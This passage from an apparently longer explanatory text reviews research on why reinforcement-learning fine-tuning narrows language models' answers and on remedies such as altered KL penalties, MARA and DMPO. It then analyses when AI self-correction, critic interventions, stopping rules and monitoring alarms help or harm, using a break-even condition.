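The KL penalty can also cause this loss. When β is 1, the trained model's optimal odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If raters are evenly divided but the reference model's odds are 99 to 1 for one answer, the trained model's odds will be too, even with a perfect reward model. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small models and found that the reference model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible,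 because a long answer's probability is the product of many word probabilities and so is much lower than a short answer's.

They then worked out which penalty would make the model reproduce the raters' split. The answer was to drop the reference model and reward entropy:

objective = average of ( R(y) − log π(y) )

The same rearrangement as before shows that the optimum is proportional to exp(R(y)). The standard model of rater choice divides preferences in exactly these proportions, so a reward gap of 0.1 produces quizzes and barn dances in the ratio 52.5 to 47.5. Xiao and colleagues proved that any other penalty that matches preferences in this way differs only by terms that don't affect the optimum.

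In practice, the method made one small model, OPT-1.3B, write gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure that is lower for more predictable text, was 2,344, against about 7 with the ordinary KL penalty. This happened because the entropy term rewards a model for spreading probability over possible strings of words, almost all of which are meaningless. The researchers therefore kept the entropy term only for answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model, and used the KL penalty for the rest.

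For Llama-2-7B, this brought the model closer to the reward model's preferences, reducing the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57, but perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. The answers also became more than twice as long, and their entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. These figures don't show that the method made the answers more varied. Xiao and colleagues would use it only for questions without a single correct answer.

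### The direction of the divergence

Another explanation for narrow answers is the direction in which training measures the KL divergence between the model π and the target p. The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ p), averages over the model's answers. It heavily penalizes the model for producing answers that are rare in the target, but answers the model omits hardly enter the average. The forward divergence, KL(p ‖ π), averages over the target's answers, so it heavily penalizes the model for omitting answers that are common in the target.

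Suppose the target is 49% quizzes, 49% barn dances and 2% nonsense, and the model is too limited to match it. It can manage only one of these two fits:

| Fit | Quiz | Barn dance | Nonsense | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 97% | 1% | 2% | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Broad | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Minimizing the reverse divergence selects the narrow fit, so researchers call it mode-seeking. Minimizing the forward divergence, called mass-covering, selects the broad fit, which keeps the barn dance but also a lot of nonsense.

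The optimum derived above minimizes KL(π ‖ G), a reverse divergence. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that models lose diversity because of this divergence, and that the target is sound. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame the reverse divergence.

### A target that is already narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. The contrast between mode-seeking and mass-covering depends on the model being unable to fit the target. A model that could produce the 49–49–2 split would have a divergence of zero in both directions. They argue that because large language models are very flexible, the shape of the target matters more than the direction of the divergence. If the target favours the quiz by 22,000 to 1, a model that perfectly optimizes the divergence in either direction will collapse onto the quiz.

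They also examine what happens if developers reverse the penalty itself and use KL(ref ‖ π). This doesn't amount to minimizing a forward divergence to G. It produces a different target:

target(y) = β · ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference odds, so the repair café gains nothing.

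When rewards are unequal, though, this formula favours the higher-reward answer much less strongly than the usual one does. If the only two answers are a quiz and a barn dance, equally likely at the start and with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, then at a β of 0.05 the reversed penalty favours the quiz by about 4 to 1 and the usual penalty by about 7 to 1. At a β of 0.01, the ratios are about 20 to 1 and 22,000 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that neither penalty guarantees variety, but the choice between them can still matter a great deal.

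The two groups also define diversity differently. When every correct answer earns the same reward, Kruszewski and colleagues want the trained model to keep the reference model's proportions among correct answers, because this preserves the reference model's variety. GX-Chen and colleagues want all good answers to have similar probabilities, so they don't count a target as diverse if it keeps one good answer 30 times as likely as another.

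One of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that the target isn't the whole explanation. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B to reply with either 1 or 2. Because both answers earned the same reward, the optimum should keep the original model's odds between them. But without the researchers' remedy, all but one run ended with a single answer. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the original model favoured, so the others must have settled on 2, which a target that favours 1 can't explain.

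*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward pushes a model towards collapse, and that a KL penalty only counteracts that push. A model that happens to answer 2 more often is also rewarded for 2 more often, so an early lead can grow. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability. An outcome that is ten times rarer then receives ten times the reward when it appears, and in the ideal case the model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their original rewards.

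The narrowing can start even earlier, with the raters. *Sample What You Say* lists their preference for typical text among the proposed causes. If so, the quiz may get its extra 0.1 just for being familiar. *SAGE* points to the reference model, because a penalty for departing from it can entrench the strategies it already uses most. Removing the penalty could let the model being trained exploit flaws in the reward, so the method instead adjusts the reference model during training.

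### Raising the reward for rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the target gives every good answer the same probability. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adds a few steps to ordinary training:

1. Sample a batch of answers and pick out those with a reward at or above a threshold.
2. Among these, choose the answer z that is most probable under the reference model as an anchor.
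3. Replace the reward of each answer y above the threshold with R(z) + β · ( log ref(z) − log ref(y) ).
4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

With β at 0.05, the repair café's reward rises from 1 to 1.17, because the idea is 30 times rarer than the quiz and 0.05 · log 30 is 0.17. In the formula for the optimum, this increase multiplies the café's weight by 30, so the two ideas become equally likely.

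This protects rare answers only if they appear in the batch and pass the threshold. It also ignores differences in quality above the threshold and gives a bonus to any sufficiently improbable bad answer that the reward model scores too highly.

In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs gave both answers almost equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B, another small model, on real chat prompts and tested it on creative questions. The table compares MARA, using either direction of penalty, to GRPO and RLOO, two common reinforcement learning methods.

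| Model | Training reward | Reward from a different model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

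MARA barely lowered the training reward and scored better with the other reward model. But GRPO and RLOO had caused little narrowing for it to reverse. They hardly changed the number of different answers, which had standard errors of about 0.25, and they increased the variety of wording. They did reduce the variety of meaning, and MARA didn't restore it. Only the forward version of MARA raised the number of different answers by much more than the standard error.

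The researchers also used MARA to search for drug-like molecules. On one task, it found 6,834 different molecules that scored at least 0.80, compared with 6,569 for the existing method. But the molecules were less varied on a broader measure of structural diversity, which fell from 67 to 59.

### Keeping every kind of correct proof

Kruszewski and colleagues accept the reference model's proportions and change how training approaches the target. Their model writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Let v(y) be 1 if a proof passes the check and 0 if it fails. The target is

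target(y) = ref(y) · v(y) / Z

where Z is the share of the reference model's proofs that pass. If it gets 10% right, the target makes every correct proof ten times as likely and removes the rest.

The method approaches this target using a family of divergences with a setting α. The divergence is close to the forward KL divergence when α is near 0 and to the reverse KL divergence when α is near 1. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a prover with 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 solvable problems and tested each model on 200 others, with 256 attempts per problem. They measured precision, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and coverage, the chance that at least one of the 256 does.

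Training can raise a model's precision, the share of its attempts that succeed, while lowering its coverage, the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Suppose a model proves one theorem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average precision is 25.5%. With 256 attempts at each theorem, it is almost certain to prove the first and has a 92% chance of proving the second, so its average coverage is about 96%. If training raises the first success rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero, average precision rises to 47.5% and average coverage falls to 50%.

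In the experiment, GRPO without a KL penalty did much better than the original model on the first attempt, but the original had overtaken it by the sixteenth. With α at 0.25, the new method had the best coverage of any method tested and was more precise than the original model, though less precise than GRPO. With α close to 1, it matched the precision of the reinforcement learning methods, usually with better coverage.

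After GRPO training, the model also failed in 256 attempts to solve some problems that the original model could solve. With α at 0.25, this happened with only three problems. A strong ordinary KL penalty kept the number about as low, which suggests that changing the divergence isn't the only way to protect rare solutions.

The researchers measured variety directly by looking at which commands and earlier theorems the proofs used. One of their measures was the chance that two of these, picked at random, would differ. Models that used a wider range of commands and theorems tended to have better coverage and worse precision. On one problem, the model trained with GRPO produced 16 identical proofs.

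These results are strong evidence that the choice of divergence affects variety when a reliable checker is available, although they come from one model and one task. The loss of precision would be harder to accept where a filter enforces a safety rule, because a broader model is more likely to produce something the filter was meant to exclude. Kruszewski and colleagues raise this concern themselves.

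### Matching within a group of answers

The full target is usually impossible to calculate, because a model can give far too many answers. Li and colleagues' method, DMPO, works with the small group of answers that GRPO already samples for each question. GRPO rewards each answer according to how it compares with the group's average. DMPO adds a penalty that works in three steps:

1. It gives each answer in the group a target share proportional to exp(R/α), where α here is a temperature that controls how strongly the target favours high rewards.
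2. It calculates the model's own shares from the average log probability per token, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage.
3. It averages the squared differences between the two sets of shares and adds this, times a weight, to GRPO's loss.

Li and colleagues present this as an approximation to the forward divergence. They use squared differences because the forward divergence can make training unstable when a probability approaches zero.

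The tests of DMPO covered ten kinds of optimization problem, such as finding a short route through many cities. A model can easily find a valid route and still miss much better ones. The tests measured this with a quality ratio, which compares each solution with one from a conventional algorithm and counts invalid solutions as zero. On the text version, the quality ratio was 43.9% with DMPO and 40.1% with GRPO, and the share of valid solutions was 85.3% with DMPO and 83.4% with GRPO. On a version with images, the quality ratios were 43.1% and 38.4%. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% with DMPO and 42.5% with GRPO, so there was no sign that DMPO reduced accuracy.

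It is less clear whether the model's answers became more varied. Li and colleagues mostly infer diversity from quality, reasoning that a model that explores more should find better solutions. The one direct measure they discuss, entropy, was lower with DMPO than with GRPO. They call this "structured diversity", but lower entropy could also mean that the model was producing fewer, better solutions.

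The matching penalty also did little by itself. On the version with images, a model trained with the penalty but without GRPO's reward term scored 38.5%, about the same as with GRPO alone. This is probably partly because the target leaves bad answers with a sizable share. For four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives target shares of 31%, 31%, 28% and 11%. The model needs the ordinary reward to eliminate the useless last answer.

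### Choosing preference pairs for variety

Developers can also widen a model's answers by changing the training data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) describes ReDiPO, a method for building pairs that favour unusual answers. It samples answers from a model before and after post-training. The post-trained model rewrites the earlier model's answers, which tend to be more varied but less polished, and a filter removes those that are unsafe or don't follow the instructions. Among the remaining answers with similar quality scores, ReDiPO marks as preferred whichever adds most to the variety already present.

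ReDiPO improved diversity on NoveltyBench for three models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Comparing only answers of similar quality is sensible because a pair can then teach the model variety without teaching it to prefer worse answers. But this relies on the quality score being fair to unusual answers. If the repair café gets a low score because it is unfamiliar, it will never be in a pair that could reward its novelty.

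Length can distort these comparisons too. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) keeps the two answers in each pair within five words of each other in length, so the model can't learn to vary the length of its answers instead of the ideas. Training on only 3,000 pairs made two models' answers more diverse. *Forty Shades of Blue* rewards diversity only when an answer is good enough for its prompt.

### The weight a target gives to rare answers

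Distribution matching helps preserve unusual proofs here, although it erased tumors from brain scans when the target set contained too few of them. Kruszewski and colleagues' target includes every correct proof the reference model can produce, so a model that drops one moves further from the target. The Lean checker also tests each proof individually against its theorem.

To compare the remedies on a single question, suppose the reference model suggests a quiz 60% of the time (reward 1), a barn dance 18% (reward 0.9), a repair café 2% (reward 1) and one unusable idea 20% (reward 0). The filter and MARA's threshold both accept any answer with a reward of at least 0.9.

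| Target | Quiz | Barn dance | Repair café | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 93% | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 97% | 0.001% | 3% | 0% |
| Filtered reference model | 75% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| MARA, β = 0.05 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Reward divided by probability | 34% | 31% | 34% | 0% |
| Preference matching | 31% | 28% | 31% | 11% |

Even if a model matched its target perfectly, the barn dance's share would range from almost nothing to a third, depending on the target. Of these targets, the ordinary KL penalty most reduces the share of an answer that raters like slightly less. Filtering leaves a rare answer about as rare as before. Preference matching treats the unusable idea as a minority taste, so it suits only questions of opinion.

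Equal shares aren't always right either. *Sample What You Say* points out that restoring diversity is no substitute for matching a specified distribution. If a hall committee wants 70% of its events to be quiet and 30% to be loud, an even split is a mistake. *MaD-RL* (2026) trains a model towards such stated shares. Its starting model wrote almost all of its mathematics solutions in English and its programs in Python. The method rewards both correctness and the mix of languages across a group of answers. *PolyAlign* (Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses separate human reference distributions for different languages, kinds of conversation and answer lengths, so that the model doesn't learn one average style for all of them. ConDo matched cells within each type for a similar reason.

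An answer also has to occur before training can reinforce it. GRPO, MARA and DMPO all learn from answers the model samples, and the filtered target gives no weight to anything the reference model would never produce. If the model suggests a repair café once in 10,000 answers, a batch of 32 will include that suggestion about 0.3% of the time, and its reward will have no effect in the other batches.

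## When an AI's corrections break more than they mend

Most remedies for narrow answers change what a model learns in training. Developers also correct a model's work afterwards, by asking it to check its own answer or by having a second model monitor it and intervene. These corrections can fix mistakes, but they can also damage work that was fine, and there is more to damage when the original work is better.

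### The break-even condition

Suppose an AI agent handles 100 bookings for the village hall and gets 80 right. A second model reviews them all. It fixes 6 of the 20 mistakes but introduces errors into 8 of the 80 correct bookings, which leaves the hall with 78 correct bookings.

Let a be the success rate without correction. The recovery rate r is the share of failures that correction mends, and the disruption rate d is the share of successes that it breaks. Then

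change in success rate = (1 − a)·r − a·d

In the example, a is 0.8, r is 0.3 and d is 0.1, so the change is 0.06 − 0.08, a loss of two percentage points. The reviewer fixes 30% of the bad bookings and spoils only 10% of the good ones, but it still does net harm because good bookings outnumber bad ones by four to one. Sound items similarly outnumbered faulty ones in the example of the inspector's false flags.

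Correction helps only if (1 − a)·r is greater than a·d. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write this as a condition on the failure rate, which has to exceed d/(r + d). Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, study models that revise their own answers, and they recommend another round only when

r / d > a / (1 − a)

They call r the error correction rate and d the error introduction rate. Dividing both sides of the original condition by (1 − a)·d gives their version, so all three inequalities are equivalent. A model that is right 90% of the time must correct errors at nine times the rate at which it introduces them, and a model that is right 99% of the time must correct them at 99 times that rate.

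If the model revises its work repeatedly and the rates stay the same, each round gives

new a = a·(1 − d) + (1 − a)·r

The success rate then settles at r/(r + d), wherever it started. With the reviewer's rates, that is 75%. The booking agent would fall from 80% to 78%, then 76.8%, toward that level, while an agent that started at 50% would improve. Real rates probably change from round to round, since the easiest mistakes are fixed first.

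### Models that revise their own answers

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier experiments, concluded that self-correction works well when reliable outside feedback is available, such as the results of running a program against its tests. The survey found no convincing success on general tasks when a model was only prompted to criticise itself.

Liu and Meng tested seven more recent models on mathematics and reasoning questions. Repeated self-correction raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6, and left o4-mini's unchanged. The others, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. An error introduction rate of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that did not.

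GPT-4o-mini broke only 2% of its correct answers, but its accuracy fell by 6.2 points, presumably because the damage built up over several rounds. When the researchers told it to verify an answer before changing it, it broke none, and its accuracy rose by 0.2 points. Since they changed only the prompt, this is good evidence that breaking correct answers caused the loss. The tiny gain also shows that a model can stop breaking correct answers without getting much better at fixing wrong ones. Liu and Meng suspect that getting better at fixing them would take further training.

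Stronger models have appeared since, but greater ability alone doesn't make the condition easier to meet. As a model gets more answers right, its disruption rate has to fall, or revising its answers in the same way will do more damage.

Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, borrow some of the control engineer's constraints. Their system, built on the older model GPT-4, works as follows:

1. It gives an answer an error score, based on whether five fresh attempts agree, how confident the model says it is, and whether each step follows from the one before.
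2. If the score is above 0.3, it identifies the likely kind of error and asks for a specific repair.
3. It stops when the score hardly changes, and restores the previous version if a repair raises the score by more than 0.1.

The threshold of 0.3 acts as a dead band, a range in which the system makes no correction. Final accuracy was 79.8% at this threshold, 77.5% at 0.2 and 75.9% at 0.5. It was 58.4% without any correction and 73.6% with the best earlier method.

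Wu and colleagues also report that "overshoot", in which a correction makes an answer worse, fell from 13.9% of tasks with that earlier method to 8.2%. But they measure overshoot with their own error score, which the system also uses to decide what to undo. The accuracy figures allow a more direct estimate. The system fixed 68.7% of wrong answers, which would have raised accuracy to 87.0% if it had left every right answer intact. Accuracy was only 79.8%, so the system must have made about 12% of the right answers wrong. The same calculation gives between 15% and 16% for the earlier method, so the system did improve on it, but by less than the overshoot figures suggest.

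At those rates, the system would leave accuracy unchanged if about 85% of the work was already right, and would lower it by about four points if 90% was. It did well in the test partly because the researchers had planted an error in 360 of the 440 tasks.

Late corrections can cause a different problem. In *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, Itkin (2026) finds that delayed checking can make the beliefs of a group of language models unstable, much as a slow response can lead an operator to overcorrect. The effect disappeared when the models gave grounded answers to factual questions, because the truth then acted as an absorbing boundary. Once the group reached the truth, it didn't leave, so d in the break-even condition was zero.

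### Predicting a failure without preventing it

A developer can have a second model, called a critic, watch an agent at work and step in when the agent seems likely to fail, instead of correcting finished answers. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic that predicted failure very well on tasks it hadn't seen. Given one step from a run that later failed and one from a run that later succeeded, it rated the step from the failed run as riskier about 94% of the time.

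They then let the critic intervene, either by undoing the agent's last action and letting it try again or by leaving the action in place and adding a warning. They tested both interventions with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities adjusted to be less overconfident. An agent could take up to 15 actions and receive up to three interventions. The tasks were HotPotQA, whose questions require several facts; GAIA, a harder set of assistant tasks; and ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores.

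| Tasks | Agent | Success unaided | Best result with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The critic never improved results on HotPotQA or GAIA. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, it helped a little, but only Qwen's gain was statistically significant. But a low success rate isn't enough to make correction worthwhile. Qwen failed four out of five GAIA tasks without the critic and did even worse with it.

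In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions with Qwen, the agent would have answered 58 correctly without help. The critic's interventions mended 7 of the 42 failures but broke 11 of the 58 successes, a net loss of four correct answers. In one broken case, the question was which Cantonese slang term can mean "ghost man" and refer to Westerners. The agent immediately gave the right answer, gweilo. After three interventions, it gave Chinese characters instead of the English spelling the question called for.

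Every broken success the researchers traced began with an intervention in the first two steps, when the agent already had the answer. MiniMax often failed to recover after an interruption. On HotPotQA, the share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

The critic's corrections to the agent's reasoning are a form of tampering, like the adjustments in the funnel experiment. Running the agent with and without the critic shows the damage.

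Even if the critic predicted failures perfectly, its interventions would leave most of them uncorrected. The researchers calculated that if the critic intervened only in runs that were going to fail, so that d was zero, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA would rise from 57.0% to 64.7%. That would correct 18% of its failures, compared with 16% for GLM and 11% for MiniMax. The interventions were crude, and more specific ones might do better, but MiniMax's success rate fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%, when the researchers replaced the standard warning with an explanation written for the situation.

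The success rates are solid evidence of harm, at least for HotPotQA and MiniMax. The separate estimates of r and d are less reliable. The pooled counts for GLM on HotPotQA and GAIA list 58 recoveries and only 13 disruptions, which would be a substantial gain, but none of the main results shows one. Some recoveries and disruptions also happen by chance. By the researchers' figures, choosing the better of two unaided runs would raise Qwen's success rate by 11 points, so about 11 questions in 100 must change from wrong to right between runs without a critic, and a similar number must change from right to wrong.

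### Testing the correction on a few tasks first

Vasudev and colleagues recommend piloting a critic on 50 to 100 tasks before deploying it. A team runs the same tasks with and without intervention, estimates r and d, and deploys the critic only if the failure rate is well above d/(r + d).

In the pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, corrections repaired about 12% of failures (r) and broke about 56% of successes (d), so they would help overall only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and the pilot therefore predicted a gain of nearly five points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. The pilot correctly predicted a gain, but its estimate of d rests on very few cases because only about five of the 50 tasks succeeded without correction.

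Within a single pilot, the formula adds nothing to a plain comparison of success rates, because the two are equal by definition. It becomes useful when the team expects the failure rate to change, for instance because the agent will soon get easier work, and has reason to think r and d won't change. Vasudev and colleagues think those rates depend mostly on the agent, but *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repairing their own programs, finds that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. Until somebody settles this, it is safer to pilot the agent on the kind of work it will do.

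### Waiting for an agent to recover

Many errors need no outside correction. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of AI agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of these errors themselves. One agent looking up flights typed the departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed the problem a step later and returned to the airline's site.

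Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on the web, though one recovery took 78 steps. Agents recovered from 55% of errors on desktop tasks but only 33% on the web. Desktop recovery rates also varied by model, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovering from 46% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%.

These figures also affect how to measure correction. A critic's results have to be compared with what would have happened without the critic, as with the baselines for side effects. If a critic steps in after each of 100 errors and the agent recovers from 60, but would have recovered from 52 anyway, the critic raised the recovery rate by only 8 percentage points.

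Agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they recovered from every error, but only about 20% of those on which they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably make both recovery and success more likely, so this difference doesn't show that leaving an agent alone makes it succeed.

A simple rule is to forbid early interventions. When Vasudev and colleagues allowed the critic to act only after the fifth step, Qwen answered 53% of the HotPotQA questions correctly, compared with 49% when interventions came at random steps at the critic's usual rate and 57% with no interventions. On ALFWorld, the same delay turned a small gain into a loss when the intervention was to undo the last action. Waiting protects an agent that is doing well, but it can leave a struggling one without help until it is too late.

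Duan and colleagues tried to predict which errors an agent would resolve. Their method, ReCoF, combines patterns learned from past recoveries with a language model's assessment of the current error. It identified 59% to 75% of the errors that went unresolved, depending on the agent. A system that intervened only when ReCoF predicted no recovery would therefore miss at least a quarter of them. The researchers didn't run any interventions, so they don't know whether the errors ReCoF flags can be fixed.

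### Helping before there is a mistake

An AI tutor that interrupts a student early may help with the current problem but reduce learning. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistants Overassist*, using a small language model as the student. Four models acted as the teacher: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt at most once.

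The researchers also asked 50 people to teach, using 30 brain teasers and the same student reasoning. The half who saw the reasoning bit by bit, as the models had, stepped in on 74% of attempts, compared with 94% for the models. On average, these people waited until they had seen 74% of the student's reasoning, while the models interrupted after 24%. On the six teasers that the student would have solved alone, the models stepped in 72% of the time and people 37%.

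Across all 1,500 problems, which also covered mathematics and debugging, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B typically interrupted before they had seen 100 characters. Text that short can hardly contain a mistake, so these models were mostly not responding to one. The results were similar when the researchers told models to intervene only when truly necessary.

When the models were given a student's complete reasoning and told whether the final answer was right, they almost never interrupted a student who was going to succeed. They can evidently hold back when the information shows help isn't needed. A real tutor doesn't have that information, but can get some of it by waiting.

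The early help still did more good than harm by the break-even condition. About 26% of interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5% did the reverse. The student had got only 43% of the problems right unaided, which left many wrong answers to correct. The models also revealed the full solution to brain teasers more often than people did, in 14% of their messages compared with 5% of people's.

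If this help harms real students, it does so by suppressing attempts they would have learned from. The tutor raises the score on the current problem by replacing the student's own attempt. The experiment only hints at this harm. After being helped, the simulated student did no better on a related problem than it would have with no preparation, but it didn't do clearly worse either. A language model playing a student is also weak evidence of how a child's persistence or confidence would change.

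### Learned rules for stopping an agent

Developers often stop AI agent runs that look hopeless, using rules such as a limit on the number of steps. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) learn such rules from past runs and prove bounds on how often the rules will stop a run that would have succeeded. A rule might match when the agent repeats an earlier action and a tool reports an error. They search thousands of conditions for the combination of rules that best separates past failures from past successes.

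A single match doesn't stop the run. The method keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1 and changes at each step like a gambler's winnings:

new evidence = old evidence × exp(λX) / (1 − p + p · exp(λ))

Here X is 1 if any rule matches at that step and 0 otherwise, p is a reference rate of matching, and λ is the size of the bet. The system stops the run when the evidence reaches 1/α, so a smaller α requires more evidence. In the researchers' test, p was 0.78, λ was about 0.33 and α was 0.01. Each matching step multiplied the evidence by about 1.07, and each step without a match multiplied it by 0.77, which undid roughly four matches. With no misses, the evidence took 73 matching steps to reach the threshold of 100.

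Chen and colleagues tried this on a bug-fixing agent built on the small model Ministral 3 8B. They learned the rules from 180 runs and tested them on 120 others, of which 98 failed and 22 succeeded when left alone. The rules would have stopped 29 of the failures and 3 of the successes, and cut the text the model had to process and produce by about 34%.

Among the runs that continued, the share that succeeded rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but the number of bugs fixed fell from 22 to 19. Someone who looked only at the finished work would see an improvement, even though three good solutions were lost because the runs that led to them resembled failures. This is suppression on a small scale, and it may be acceptable because the developer could use the savings for new attempts. The rules only stop runs and repair nothing, so r is zero and only those savings can make the rules worthwhile.

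The guarantee improves on a step limit chosen by guesswork, but it depends on future runs resembling past ones and on the learned rules staying fairly stable when one training run is left out. The test is also too small to estimate the actual error rate precisely. With 3 mistakes in 22, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. Limiting the overall rate of false stops also doesn't specifically protect unusual successes. An agent that fixes a bug by an odd route, with many failed attempts, is more likely than others to be stopped.

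### Choosing among finished attempts

A developer can avoid interrupting good work by letting several attempts finish and picking one. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that a perfect judge choosing the better of two HotPotQA runs would raise Qwen's success rate to 68.0%, compared with 64.7% for perfectly predicted interventions. For MiniMax, the figures were 75.0% and 68.0%. When they instead used the critic's scores to choose between runs that disagreed, GLM gained 1.5 points and Qwen lost 2.6, but the runs disagreed on only 11 tasks for GLM and 8 for Qwen.

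*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), from the CLAI research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, describes a system that repeatedly rewrites its own instructions for detecting symptoms in clinical records. The share of true cases the system found swung between all and none from one version to the next, and the swings were worse for rarer symptoms.

The group first added an agent to guide the process. When the system became too cautious, the agent pushed it to flag more patients, but pushed too far. The next version overcorrected in the other direction, and the swings grew. This is a near-textbook case of tampering. The group then prevented the collapse by replacing the agent with a selector, which picked the best version after all of them were finished.

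The same experiment produced a clear case of suppression. Only 3% of the patients had brain fog, a symptom of long COVID, and one version of the system reached 95% accuracy without finding any of them. A system that called every patient normal would have scored about 97%. Choosing among finished versions by accuracy would not have helped, because it would have favoured the versions that missed every case. Selection avoids the damage done by interrupting, but it protects rare cases only if the score gives weight to finding them.

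### An alarm at two standard deviations

Language models are also beginning to adjust physical processes, where tampering was first studied. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, designed a group of agents to run machines that carry a continuous sheet of material over rollers, as in printing. One agent watches performance and raises an alert when

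distance from baseline performance > 2σ

where σ reflects the normal variability of the process. An alert sends the problem to another agent, which proposes new controller settings. The system applies them only if a simulation shows that they are safe, robust and better than the current ones. If retuning doesn't restore performance, the monitoring agent calls for maintenance.

The published tests were in simulation, and the researchers left trials on real machines for later. They began with a poorly matched controller and let the agents retune it. The typical error in the sheet's tension fell by 56% in one scenario and 82% in another, which shows that the agents can improve a poorly matched controller. The tests didn't measure false alarms, because the researchers didn't leave a well-tuned process running to count how often the monitor signaled that a change was needed.

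The framework combines three measures (accuracy, overshoot and settling time) into one distance, so its false-alarm rate could be well above the inspector's 4.6% at two standard deviations. If the three measures varied independently around the baseline, each with standard deviation σ, the distance would exceed 2σ in 26% of checks on a stable process.

The simulation check would block some of the unnecessary adjustments that followed, if the simulation was accurate enough to identify them. Any that got through would be tampering. There is little risk of suppressing legitimate variation here, because nobody wants uneven tension in a sheet of plastic. An operator could measure the false-alarm rate by running the monitor on a stable machine for a few days without letting it change any settings.
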